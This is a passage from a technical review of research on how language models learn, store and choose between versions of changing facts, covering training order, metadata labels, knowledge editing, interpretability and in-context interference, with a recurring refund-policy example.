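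Near-copies are common even in cleaned data. Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a collection whose creators had already removed documents with a similarity above 0.8. They chose passages with about 1,000 exact copies and estimated that each had another 4,000 close variants. In an earlier study, *Mosaic Memory* (2024), they found that almost 30% of the repeated passages they sampled from the Pile had a variant with at most 4 of 100 tokens changed. They sampled only repeated passages in both studies, so ordinary text will have fewer variants. Some variants are separate texts that share a template, such as the Wikipedia articles on French communes.

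### Reading a page that has changed

A model's training data may also affect how well it reads a document in its context. In *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) took Wikipedia passages from six reading tests and collected earlier or later versions of each that still contained the answer. They scored how similar in meaning each version was to the article in a model's training data, then gave eight open models the edited passages and asked them the test questions.

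Accuracy generally fell as similarity fell. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, OLMo-2-7B answered 71.1% correctly for the most similar passages and 12.5% for the least similar. The decline was less steep on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages. Human readers showed no consistent decline, so the edits had not simply made the passages unreadable.

The 12.5% may be unreliable, because random yes-or-no guesses would score about 50%. The lowest group may have held very few questions, or the model may have answered in a form that the scoring didn't accept. More importantly for version confusion, two refund policies that differ in four words would probably fall in the most similar group, where the models did best, and every edit preserved the original answer. The study shows that models read familiar text better, but it doesn't test whether a model that learned "30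 days" will misread a page that now says "14".

### From the best-fitting version to the answer

Perplexity has a similar limitation because it averages over all the tokens in a page, and versions share most of those tokens. A model whose effective cutoff for the shop's website falls in the period of version 3 may still have learned the 14-day rule, and could give it if a customer mentioned version 4.

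*ViAdminShift* (2026) found this kind of hidden knowledge by testing models on Vietnam's 2025 reform of its administrative map. In most cases where a model had learned about a change, it still gave the old answer to a plain question without documents. For one group of units that the reform absorbed into others, 12 of 16 models gave only the old answer at least 89% of the time when the prompt contained no date. *ViAdminShift* suggests that lagging effective cutoffs and the amount of older text may explain this preference, but it didn't examine training data. Audits do examine the data, but they can't show why a model gives one version when asked. Testing the cause requires researchers to control the training, for example by varying the order or labels of the texts.

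## Experiments that control what a model is trained on

To find out whether reading order or missing labels cause version confusion, researchers have to train models themselves and change one thing at a time. Zhao and Zhu (2026) did this in *Specialists Learn Faster*, using training text about invented people whose lives change from year to year.

### Reading history in order or shuffled

The training text describes 25,000 people with six attributes each. Birthdays and birth cities never change. A person's university and field of study change about three times, and the employer and its city about ten times. Each person appears in 1,000 short records dated from 2000 to 2024, and a record for 2010 gives all six attributes as they stood that year.

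Zhao and Zhu arranged the records in two ways. In the chronological text, each person's records appear in order from 2000 to 2024, mixed in with other people's. In the shuffled text, all the records are in random order. They made three copies of each text, with the year at the start of every record, half of the records, or none. They then trained models with 110 million to 682 million parameters (weights) on these six texts and asked them dated and undated questions. A dated question names a year, and any value the person held that year counts as correct. For an undated question, the correct answer is the latest value.

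Models trained on dated records in chronological order did well on the years they had just been trained on and poorly on the rest. Zhao and Zhu call these models specialists. Training went through the text five times, and on each pass the models' performance on the early years improved and then declined again. A chatbot trained this way would answer correctly about version 4 of the refund policy but could easily give the February customer the wrong deadline, even if he mentioned his purchase date.

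Models trained on shuffled dated records, which Zhao and Zhu call generalists, answered dated questions well for every period but did worse on undated ones. One such model, whose training data had years on half of the records, got about 98% of dated questions right but only 25% of undated ones. It could produce the latest values when a question named the year. But its undated records came from all 25 years, so nothing in its training favored the latest values when a question had no date.

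### How much the year helps a prediction

The chronological models saw a year at the start of every record and still didn't learn to rely on it. Zhao and Zhu explain this by working out how much the year can improve a prediction. Let I be the fact in question, such as one person's employer, Y the year, and V the value. Over any stretch of training records, the loss of a model that uses the year is

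L = the average of −log p(V | I, Y)

where p(V | I, Y) is the probability that the model gives to the correct value. The derivation compares the best possible model that ignores the year with the best possible model that uses it:

1. A model that ignores the year gives each value a probability r(V | I). Its average loss equals H(V | I) plus a penalty for any mismatch between r and how often each value really occurs. H(V | I) is the entropy, the uncertainty about the value that remains once the fact is known. The penalty is never negative, and it is zero when r matches the real frequencies, so the lowest possible loss without the year is H(V | I).
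2. The same argument for a model that uses the year gives a lowest loss of H(V | I, Y), the uncertainty that remains once both the fact and the year are known.
3. The gain from knowing the year is the difference between the two:

R = H(V | I) − H(V | I, Y) = MI(V; Y | I)

The last term is the conditional mutual information between value and year, which is how much learning the year reduces uncertainty about the value of a known fact.

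The refund policy makes this concrete, with the version number in place of the year. The version number settles the refund period completely, so the lowest loss with the label is always zero, and the gain equals the lowest loss without it:

| What the model reads in one stretch of training | Gain from the version label |
|---|---|
| Only version 3 | 0 bits |
| 99 copies of version 3 and 1 of version 4 | 0.08 bits |
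| 9 copies of version 3 and 1 of version 4 | 0.47 bits |
| Equal numbers of both | 1 bit |

Chronological training resembles the first two rows. In Zhao and Zhu's chronological text, 99% of consecutive records about the same person repeated the previous value, compared with about 20% after shuffling. Knowing the year could save at most 0.01 bits per record in a chronological stretch and 0.69 bits in a shuffled one.

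The chronological and shuffled texts contain the same records, so the year is equally useful in both when each text is taken as a whole. But training adjusts the weights after every batch, and in chronological text a model can predict almost every batch without the year. In shuffled text, different employers of the same person appear close together, and the model can tell which one is correct only from the year.

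The usual shuffling of pretraining text should therefore help models learn version labels, if the copies still have them. The benefit shrinks when one version far outnumbers the other. The formula gives the maximum gain for a perfect predictor, so a real model may learn the label slowly or not at all.

### What it costs to learn the next change

Chronological training did make later updates faster. Zhao and Zhu taught each model one new fact at a time, such as a new employer, by training a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. They counted the training steps until the new value became more probable than any competing value. Models trained chronologically needed 27% to 58% fewer steps to overwrite a known fact than models trained on shuffled data. For the largest models trained without dates, the median was 49 steps after chronological training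 and 118 after shuffled training.

A second formula predicts the number of steps from measurements made before the update:

steps ≈ D / (η × A × ‖g₀‖₁)

D is the gap between the log-probabilities of the competing value and the new value. The learning rate η sets the size of each step, and A is a constant that Zhao and Zhu fitted once. The term ‖g₀‖₁ is the size of the first gradient, which measures how strongly the loss responds to small changes in the adapter. The predicted step counts correlated at 0.91 with the real ones. The starting gap was often about the same for both kinds of model, but chronological models closed it about 2.5 times as fast.

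A low step count is limited evidence that a model has replaced the old value, because an update counts as finished once the new value is even slightly more probable than the old one. But chronological models kept their advantage under stricter rules, including one that required the new value to reach a probability of at least 0.5.

Zhao and Zhu then combined the two arrangements. They shuffled the dated records from before 2021 and kept each person's later records in order, with half of the years removed. The model accurately answered dated questions about the past and undated questions about the present. It also needed 16% to 44% fewer update steps than a model trained on the same records fully shuffled.

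They tried a similar training method on Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model from 2024 that already had real-world knowledge. The extra training covered 5,324 facts whose answers changed between 2001 and 2023, such as the head coach of Tottenham Hotspur. It presented recent answers in time order without dates, mixed with ordinary web text and dated questions about each fact's whole history. Accuracy rose from 42% to 98% on undated questions about current facts, and from 40% to 99% on questions about past years.

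These gains came partly from training text that stated the answers directly. For changing facts in the same collection that were left out of training, the model lost about a quarter of the past-year answers it had originally got right, whether the training text was ordered or shuffled. Scores on general tests fell by at most 1.1 points, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the loss. A shop that trained its chatbot this way on the history of its refund policy could make it less accurate about old warranty terms.

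### Changing facts in a trained model

Most organizations that use a model can't choose the order of its pretraining data and can only update the model afterwards. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways to update Qwen3-8B, an open model, with facts that changed between four snapshots of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. Each of the three updates supplied 500 changed facts. The tests covered 50 changed facts per update and 50 facts that stayed the same throughout.

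At first, several methods seemed to damage the model's knowledge of unchanged facts. Self-distillation, which trains a model on new material while keeping its outputs close to its earlier ones, taught the model little about the changes, yet the score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rewriting the model's instructions instead of its weights gave the highest score on changed facts, 0.24, but the score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers among several attempts, slightly improved the score on changed facts without a comparable drop on unchanged ones.

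Much of this damage disappeared in a cleaner test. In the original test, many of the supposed changes were only reformatted names or reordered lists, and nearly correct answers got no credit. After the researchers removed such changes and allowed partial credit, self-distillation's score on unchanged facts stayed level. Ordinary fine-tuning and self-distillation now neither taught the model the changes nor damaged its knowledge of unchanged facts, and even GRPO reached only about 0.22 on the last set of changed facts. The evidence here that learning new facts corrupts stable ones is therefore weak, but it is much clearer that most of these methods hardly taught the model the new facts. The benchmark also had no questions about what a changed fact had been before, so it could not detect later-version errors.

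An edit can also succeed on the sentence used for training and fail on other wordings. Nguyen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates*, edited sets of facts in Qwen3-4B and then asked about them in both the original wording and new ones. With the original wording, every editing method produced the new answer 97% to 98% of the time. On reworded questions from one collection of made-up changes to real facts, a model trained with an ordinary LoRA adapter gave the new answer 25% of the time and the old one 10% of the time. The other 65% or so of its answers were neither, much as people who had learned two lists of word pairs often failed to give the right answer without giving the older one instead.

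When Nguyen and colleagues continued training the same adapter on a different set of facts, old answers to the first set returned in 17% of cases for Qwen3-4B and 11% for Llama-3.1-8B. Testing an update only once, before the next one, would miss these errors.

The paper's method, CoRSA, raises the probability of the new answer and lowers that of the old one. It also steers training toward weights that small later changes are less likely to disturb. In the first test, it cut the rate of old answers from 10% to 1.3%. In the second, old answers returned in 8% of cases for Qwen and 4% for Llama.

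Making an old answer less likely is reasonable if the answer is false, but not if it is "30 days", which is still correct for purchases made in February. On chains of dated facts, such as the successive chief executives of Amazon, CoRSA reduced forgetting of facts outside the current update from 55% to 27% in the Llama model. Despite this large improvement, a shop using the method would still get many wrong answers about its older terms.

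Zhao and Zhu measured this side effect more directly by using four published editing methods to change a person's latest attributes, then asking dated questions about the same person's past. In the fully shuffled model, three of the methods changed 19% to 25% of the historical answers, and the fourth, ROME, changed 80%. With recent records in order, the first three changed fewer, 15% to 16%, but ROME did no better. An edit that teaches a chatbot the 14-day rule could therefore also overwrite its answer about version 3.

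O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, studied the effect of successive updates by training Qwen3-4B on twenty invented facts, one after another, such as one about a metal that melts when it gets cold. For each fact, they trained some models on the same statement in two formats and others on 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. After the twentieth fact, models trained on repeated statements answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen correctly, compared with 46% for models trained on varied examples.

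The examples used for later facts mattered most. In a separate experiment, O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact and then ten more, varying the training style for each part:

| Training for the first fact | Ten later facts as repeated statements | Ten later facts as varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9% of questions about the first fact right | 48% right |
| Varied examples | 8% right | 44% right |

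So teaching a policy thoroughly would do little to protect it from careless training on the next policy. But the repeated statements also changed the weights more, so variety may not explain the whole difference. With varied examples, the average score on a small set of general tests still fell from 81% to 62% after twenty facts.

The models retained some trace of the lost facts. When a model failed every question about a fact after training on repeated statements, O'Neill and colleagues found that the log probability of the original statement had still kept a median of 69% of its increase. Of the wrong answers, 69% contained material from facts taught later. This looks like retroactive interference, although these facts concerned different subjects and were not versions of each other.

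Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) show in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* how training could hide a fact without erasing it. They trained a model on two groups of invented biographies, then on new people whose details overlapped with only one of the groups. Recall of the other group collapsed, partly recovered while training continued on the new people alone, and later declined slowly. Early training had shifted the model's internal representations of all the old facts in the same direction, toward the new answers, while mostly preserving the differences between them. In people, old responses can return after days without practice, but here they returned only because training continued. A model that stops giving the 30-day rule after an update may therefore still hold it, and a test right after the update can't show whether further training will bring it back.

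### Labels in the training text

A developer who can't rely on reading order could instead attach a label to each document. In an early attempt, *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024), Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues tested whether a model could learn to cite the documents behind its knowledge. They gave each of 100,000 documents about invented people a short identifier and continued training TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on the labelled documents. They then taught it to answer questions about half of the documents with citations, and tested it on the other half.

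The position of the identifier made a large difference. When it appeared only once, at the beginning or end of a document, the model cited unfamiliar documents poorly. When it followed every sentence, the model's first choice was the right document for 47% of its correct answers. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that a single identifier becomes linked to the document as a whole rather than to the individual facts in it. This would be a serious problem for a policy that gives its version number only in the heading.

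Repeating the identifier made the training text about 80% longer. An alternative that added less text was to place the identifier once at the end of the document and train the model to recite the rest of the document before citing it. This also worked reasonably well, but the model had to write more for each answer. With either method, citations became less accurate as documents contained more facts.

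Web addresses are easier to obtain as labels, because crawlers already collect them. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put a site's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the rest. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched an ordinary model's average score on general tests while using 33% less training data. The final stretch without labels was necessary, because a model trained only on labeled text scored 29% on a set of science questions asked without labels, compared with 43% for an ordinary model.

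The label also gave users some control. On a test of common knowledge, the 1.6-billion-parameter model scored 61% when the question came with the address of a trivia site and 54% with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. But replacing the addresses with meaningless codes worked too, and Gao and colleagues conclude that the labels mainly group documents by source. That grouping would not separate versions 3 and 4 of a refund policy, because both come from the same site and would get the same domain name as a label.

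Later studies suggest that the benefit is less general. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on full web addresses. It scored better only when each question came with five worked examples. They could not reproduce the gain from domain names, possibly because they used different data and tests. Neither rough quality scores nor broad topic labels sped up training. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), Fan, Hashemi and colleagues found that more detailed quality scores and topic labels did help, so labels may need to be detailed to be useful. A full address can distinguish two versions only if the shop gives each one its own page.

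Labels can also make a model worse at questions that lack them. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, showed this with strings of symbols from 32 artificial grammars. Five choices between two sets of rules define each grammar, and a label could reveal some or all of these choices. In the labeled training text, half of the strings had their labels hidden. The researchers then gave each model the beginning of a string without any label and counted how often it completed the string grammatically:

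| Choices revealed by labels in training | First 5 symbols given | First 10 given | First 25 given |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| Three of five | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 83% |

The models trained on detailed labels failed almost completely when given a short beginning, and classifiers trained on their internal states could barely tell which grammar was in use. With a longer beginning, the models caught up, and those trained on three choices did slightly better than the unlabeled model. When Higuchi and colleagues also supplied the labels at test time, the models trained with them predicted the strings much better.

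A chatbot trained on labeled policies might do badly on an unlabeled question such as "How long do I have to return this?" Labeled training makes most sense if the shop also labels every question with the purchase date or the policy version that applies.

### The nearest test to two versions of a document

None of these experiments trained a model on long documents that match almost word for word but differ in a few important details. Khalifa and colleagues put each fact in only one document, so no two documents disagreed about a fact. The studies of web addresses measured general knowledge and reasoning, and O'Neill and colleagues taught unrelated facts.

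Zhao and Zhu's experiment with software records comes closest. They invented 25,000 software tools, each with 25 versions and six details, such as a server address and an input parameter. Some details never changed and others changed often, so records of neighboring versions mostly agreed. They trained one model on versions 1 to 21, shuffled and labeled, and then on versions 22 to 25, in order and with half of the labels removed. They trained a second model on the same records, fully shuffled.

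When a question named the version, both models answered correctly at least 99.9% of the time. When it didn't, the first model gave the latest value 98% of the time and the shuffled model only 26%. The shuffled model therefore knew the latest values and which version they belonged to, but it didn't reliably use the latest version by default. That default would help the customer who bought her lamp in March, but the customer who bought his in February would still need to name his version or purchase date in the question.

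These software records are only three sentences long and begin with the version number, so the label is close to every detail. In a refund policy, hundreds of words may separate the heading from the number of days. Most of the models are also small by current standards, between 110 million and 9 billion parameters, and most of the facts are invented. Larger models may connect a heading to a distant provision more easily, and real amendments are often also described in news reports and explanatory notes, which could help a model tell versions apart. A direct test would train otherwise identical models on pairs of near-duplicate policies and vary only how often the version number appears and how far it is from the sentence that changed.

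## How models store and select versions of a fact

Controlled training shows which conditions lead a model to mix up versions, but not what happens inside the model when it answers. Researchers can study these internal processes in open models, whose weights anyone can download and alter. Most models they have examined are again small, with 9 billion parameters or fewer.

### Tools for looking inside a model

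A language model processes text in layers, usually a few dozen. For each token it holds a long list of numbers, which every layer updates. Each layer has many attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's numbers separately. After the last layer, the model uses the numbers at the final token to give every possible next token a score, called a logit.

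Researchers use four main tools to study these numbers:

- A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the internal numbers. It gives each number a weight, adds up the results and predicts a label, such as "version 3" or "version 4". If it also works on new examples, the numbers contain information about the label.
- The logit lens applies the model's final scoring step to an earlier layer. It shows which next token the model would favor if it stopped there, though it is less reliable in the first layers.
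- Activation patching copies some of the internal numbers from one run of the model into another. If numbers from a question about version 4 change the answer to a question about version 3, those numbers influence the answer.
- Attention knockout stops chosen tokens from drawing on other chosen tokens. If the right answer then becomes less likely, the model was using that connection.

Researchers can find information in a model with probes or the logit lens, but to show that the model uses it, they have to change the computation, as patching and knockout do.

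### A newer fact that loses to an older one

A chatbot that answers "30 days" may still have the 14-day rule in its weights. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, looked for such cases in four open models, using 8,746 changes of office-holder, such as a new head of state or football coach. They compared the probabilities of the old and new names after a plain question ("Who is the ...?") and after a dated one ("As of 2022, who was the ...?"). They counted a conflict when a model preferred the old name without the date and the new name with it. They excluded changes where the new name was improbable even with the date, since the model might never have learned it. Of the rest, 4% to 10% were conflicts, depending on the model.

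They then patched the numbers at the last token of the dated question into the undated one, one layer at a time. At the most effective layer, this switched the preference to the new name in 72% to 85% of conflicts. The most effective layers were all in the upper part of the network, where the numbers at the last token already contain much of the answer, so patching them partly copies the answer itself.

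These figures come from a choice between two names, which is easier than answering an open question. When the models wrote freely, they often continued with something other than a name, and no intervention reliably made them produce the new name.

### Two biographies of one person

Nobody knows how often each name appeared in these models' training data. *Where Knowledge Collides* avoided this problem by creating the conflicts. It further trained GPT-2 XL and three other open models on biographies of invented people. The text included two biographies for each of 1,000 people, differing only in the person's university or employer, and one biography for each of another 1,000. It also trained a twin of each model on the same text without the second biographies. The first model in each pair therefore learned two endings for a prompt such as "Niels Cavalli studies at University of", and its twin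 learned one.

The logit lens showed both GPT-2 XL twins becoming steadily more certain of the next word until layer 40 of 48. After that, the twin without conflicts grew even more certain, while the other became less certain as probability shifted to competing answers. The other three models also became uncertain only in their last few layers. The two facts could still interact earlier in a form that the logit lens doesn't reveal.

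The researchers next tried to switch the conflicted model from the second biography's answer to the first's. One method patched in the output of a whole attention layer from the twin. Another, JUICE, runs the model twice. It records the 30 heads that most support the wanted answer, then amplifies their output in the second run. They repeated both tests on real-world facts from a collection called DynamicQA:

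| Model | One layer patched, invented people | One layer patched, real facts | JUICE, invented people | JUICE, real facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21% switched | 14% | 96% | 78% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 62% | 43% | 92% | 57% |
| OPT-2.7B | 67% | 30% | 99% | 68% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59% | 27% | 84% | 48% |

Both methods worked much less well on real facts. One likely reason is that fewer heads supported only one of the two answers, and amplifying a head that supports both doesn't help the model choose. The conflicts were also still partly artificial, because the researchers made each one by putting an alternative answer into the original text and training the models on it. The models may also have met either answer many times in pretraining.

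*Where Knowledge Collides* found no sign of a single mechanism for resolving conflicts, which would have been a convenient target for repairs. In each model, the study identified 5 to 27 attention heads that mattered for at least half of the people, but patching them switched only 5% to 52% of answers about invented people and 3% to 29% of answers about real facts. The study suggests that a separate set of components retrieves each fact and the stronger signal determines the answer. The search was fairly coarse and covered only attention heads, so a shared mechanism could still exist elsewhere.

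### Two routes from a date to an answer

The prompt about Niels Cavalli gave the model no basis for choosing a version, but a refund question often contains a purchase date. Niwa and colleagues traced how a year in the prompt affects the answer in four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". They kept only facts that a model got right for at least two years with different correct answers, so their results describe how models choose correctly and only indirectly how they fail.

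Attention knockout showed that the model picks up the year at two points. Blocking the tokens of "Cristiano Ronaldo" from attending to the year made the right answer less likely, mainly in the early to middle layers. Blocking the final token from attending to the year had a similar effect from the middle layers onward. Doing the same to the words in between made little difference.

The route through the subject works in three steps:

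1. The tokens of the name take in the year.
2. The numbers at the last token of the name come to favor the club for that year. When Niwa and colleagues patched these numbers from one year's prompt into another's, the score of the first year's club rose and that of the second year's fell, while other clubs' scores barely changed. Adding the average difference between the same two years for other people reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect, so this is mostly information about Ronaldo in 2010 and not a general stamp for the year.
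3. Attention heads carry this information to the final token, and the kind of fact in question determines which heads do so. Niwa and colleagues picked the tenth of heads most sensitive to the kind of fact and removed what they carried from the name. The model's top answer then changed in 52% to 67% of prompts, compared with 8% to 12% for similar heads picked at random.

On the direct route, the final token draws on the year itself, and MLPs in the upper layers turn this into a preference for one answer. To measure its strength, Niwa and colleagues took the signal that the final token receives from one year and added it to a run with another. With 2010 and 2020 as the two years, let the lead be Real Madrid's score minus Juventus's. Then

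recovery = (lead after the change − lead in the 2020 run) / (lead in the 2010 run − lead in the 2020 run)

A recovery of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the lead is as large as in the 2010 run. The direct signal gave an average recovery of 0.37 to 0.49 through the MLPs, and at most 0.01 when the researchers held the MLPs' output fixed. If Real Madrid leads by 4 points in the 2010 run and trails by 4 in the 2020 run, a recovery of 0.45 would raise its lead from −4 to −0.4, leaving Juventus narrowly ahead.

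The two routes add up. Niwa and colleagues let only the subject, only the final token, or both draw on the year, and measured how far each arrangement raised the right answer above a competitor. In three models the two separate gains came within 5% of the joint gain, and in the fourth they fell 7% short. Together, the routes accounted for 69% to 90% of the year's whole effect. Both helped on most questions, but their balance depended on the kind of fact:

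| | Political offices | Sports teams |
|---|---|---|
| Subject route's share of the two gains | 64–75% | 20–46% |
| Rise in the right answer's score after patching the subject, as a share of the difference between the two runs | 0.59–0.77 | 0.29–0.50 |
| Recovery through the direct route | 0.16–0.23 | 0.43–0.68 |

Weakening the subject route didn't strengthen the direct one, so a model doesn't automatically compensate for losing half of the signal.

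The word order of a customer's question could affect the answer, because a model processes each token using only the tokens before it. If a customer asks "How long do I have to return the lamp I bought on 10 March?", the model can't use the date when it processes the word "lamp". Niwa and colleagues always put the year first, so their study doesn't show whether models do worse when the date comes last. A shop could easily test this by putting the purchase date at the start of each question.

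### How localized the mechanism is

In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had earlier attributed much of this work to a few components. For each fact, they estimated how much every connection in a model contributed to the right answer and kept only the important ones. Certain attention heads appeared in nearly all the resulting diagrams for dated facts and in none for timeless facts, such as the color inside a fruit. They found two of these "temporal heads" in Llama 2 and one each in Qwen1.5 and Phi-3-mini.

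The heads also responded to indirect dates, such as "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens", though more weakly. In one example, Park and colleagues took a head's output from prompts the model answered correctly and added it to a prompt the model got wrong. The answer changed from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev, the right president for that year.

But switching the heads off had a modest effect. The average probability of the right dated answer fell from 29.7% to 25.6% in Llama 2, from 22.4% to 19.8% in Qwen1.5 and from 35.4% to 26.0% in Phi-3-mini, so the models kept 73% to 88% of their original scores. Scores on timeless facts changed by less than one point, so the heads do seem to specialize in time. Park and colleagues also found what they call backup heads, which were important for only some facts and years.

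The two papers agree that models handle dates in identifiable places, but disagree about how many components are involved. Park and colleagues conclude that specialized heads hold most of the ability. Niwa and colleagues describe routes that run through many heads and MLPs across many layers, and stress that a route is not a separate set of components. Switching off temporal heads causes only small drops in performance, which fits Niwa and colleagues' account better. But the papers studied different models, and nobody has removed temporal heads while measuring the two routes.

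The route may also vary with the model and the prompt. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) patched chat models between questions that differed only in the year. Patching at the subject's name restored 94% to 106% of the right answer's advantage in Llama 2 and Mistral, but only about 1% in Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and two Gemma models. They attribute the difference to the chat format, which puts several extra tokens before the answer in those four models. Niwa and colleagues found a subject route in Llama 3.1 when it completed plain sentences. A repair that targets one head or one position could therefore fail when a developer changes the model or the prompt format.

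### Questions without a date

Customers often ask "How long do I have?" without giving a date. To apply the version in force today, a model needs an estimate of the current date. Van Adrichem and colleagues studied both the year implied by a model's verb tenses and the year it gives when asked. In chat models, both usually fell near the training cutoff, but they came from different mechanisms. In OLMo2-7B, a single direction in the activations at the year token largely determined the tense. The researchers found no consistent pathway for the stated year, and the important tokens changed with the wording of the question.

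A developer can change the year a model states without changing the year its verb tenses imply, and vice versa. The researchers told models "The current year is ..." for 351 different years. A small OLMo2 model that had trained with such instructions then stated the given year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. Qwen3.5-27B had the best result for tenses, at 53%, and always stated the given year. Editing the weights to shift the tenses left the stated year almost unchanged. A chatbot that correctly reports today's date may therefore still write as if it were another year. The study didn't test whether it would also choose facts from that other year.

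Hossain and colleagues came closer to testing this by comparing two additions to their undated questions. Putting a year in front switched between 61% and 81% of the conflicts to the newer name, while telling the model to give the current, most up-to-date fact switched only between 15% and 42%. The comparison is biased toward dates, because a case counted as a conflict only if a dated question had produced the newer name. Even so, a shop has good reason to supply the purchase date or version number instead of just asking for "the current policy".

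### A trace of when the model learned something

A model could in principle prefer the newer version of a fact by keeping track of when it learned each one. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) tested whether models keep such a record. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six datasets in sequence, covering 16,000 famous people under made-up names, with each person in only one dataset. A linear probe could then distinguish people in the first dataset from people in the sixth with over 90% accuracy, including people not used to train the probe. Neighboring datasets were harder to tell apart. With more natural names and more varied sentences, accuracy for the first and sixth datasets was about 80%.

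The model could also learn to report which stage a name came from. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained it to do this in a version of the experiment with only two datasets. It was right 79.8% of the time on names left out of that extra training, compared with 50% for guessing. Differences in the model's confidence or in the size of its internal numbers explained only part of the effect.

But the trace doesn't reliably show when a version was published. When the researchers trained the model on an early dataset again, that dataset moved to the most recent position. Training on a dataset 15 times instead of 5 also made it look more recent. A widely copied version 3 could therefore look newer than a rarely copied version 4. And when pretraining text is shuffled, the order in which the model learns the versions doesn't show which one the shop published first.

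The trace was also weakest in the test that most resembled two versions of one policy. In that test, two datasets covered the same people but contained different questions about them. Probes identified which dataset a question came from only about 60% of the time, and the trace disappeared after further training on a mix of both datasets. When each person appeared in only one dataset, some of the trace remained after 30 rounds of mixed training.

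Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't claim that models use the trace in ordinary answers. Elbadry and colleagues tested whether models use a related signal. They trained probes to detect facts that had changed since a model's training, such as a football club's coach. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.95, which is the chance that a method scores a changed fact higher than an unchanged one. Methods based on the model's confidence stayed near 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

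They then removed from the models' internal numbers a direction that separated outdated answers from correct ones. In Llama 2, none of 300 answers changed, and in Mistral and Llama 3.1 fewer than 10% did. Strongly amplifying the direction lowered the outdated answer's score in all five models tested. The direction can therefore affect the models' answers, but it seems to have little influence normally. However, removing one direction may leave the same information elsewhere.

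A model can't have learned about changes that happened after its training, so these probes must rely on indirect clues, perhaps including which posts change hands often. It would be more useful to detect when a model has learned a newer answer but isn't giving it. Hossain and colleagues trained probes to do this, but their AUROC was only 0.47 to 0.66. A shop couldn't rely on such a probe to detect when its chatbot is about to answer "30 days" despite having learned the 14-day rule.

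## Tests with repeated updates inside the prompt

A shop could put the whole history of its refund policy in its chatbot's prompt instead of relying on the model's weights, but the model could still answer from the wrong version. Researchers have studied this kind of error by changing a value many times within one prompt and then asking the model for it.

### Up to 400 values for each key

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, adapted the experiments on proactive interference in people to language models. Their prompts are streams of keys and values, where a key is a category such as "landform" and a value is a word from that category. A miniature prompt of this kind might read:

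> Keep track of three items: fruit, metal, river.
>
> fruit: plum; metal: zinc; fruit: fig; river: Rhône; metal: tin; river: Tagus; fruit: quince; river: Oder; metal: lead
>
> What is the latest value of each item?

The correct answers are quince, lead and Oder. A model that answers "fig" has made the equivalent of an outdated-version error.

The real prompts had 46 keys with 3 to 400 values each, in shuffled order, and asked for the latest value of every key. Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of values, so each doubling lowered it by about the same number of percentage points. Mid-sized and large models both started at 100%. At 400 values per key, the large models still did fairly well, but all but one of the mid-sized models had dropped to 0%. When the updates came in strict sequence instead of shuffled order, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a threshold that differed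 between models, then collapsed.

Most errors were earlier values of the right key. With few updates, models tended to give a value from just before the latest one. With more updates, they gave older values, and with the most updates, they increasingly gave words that never appeared in the prompt.

### Separating old values from long prompts

More updates also make a prompt longer, and length alone could cause errors. Wang and Sun therefore ran a test with prompts of constant length. Every prompt had 46 keys with 125 or 350 values each, and only the number of keys in the question varied. Llama 4 Maverick answered almost perfectly when asked about two keys but got less than 5% right when asked about all 46. Length can't explain that drop, but neither can the number of old values per key, which also stayed the same. The test mainly shows that models make more errors when asked for the latest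 values of many keys at once.

Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, used a better control. They reassigned one variable repeatedly among unrelated lines, and compared this with equally long prompts in which nothing overwrote the variable. GPT-4o and two open models with about 70 billion parameters made errors when the prompt contained 64 old values, but made none on the matching 320-line prompts without old values. Of the 333 errors that a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, made in this kind of task, 331 were old values of the right variable.

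A simplified model of attention shows how old values can win by sheer number. Suppose that a language model copies one of the values in its prompt, and that its chance of copying a value is proportional to e raised to that value's attention score. If the current value scores Δ higher than each of k equally strong old values, then

P(current) = 1 / (1 + k × e^(−Δ))

With Δ = 3, the current value gets about 20 times as much attention as any single old one:

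| Old values in the prompt | 1 | 3 | 10 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of giving the current value | 95% | 87% | 67% | 17% | 6% |

The current value is as strong in the last column as in the first. This is close to the ratio rule for human recall, and it suggests that a few versions are much less likely to cause confusion than hundreds.

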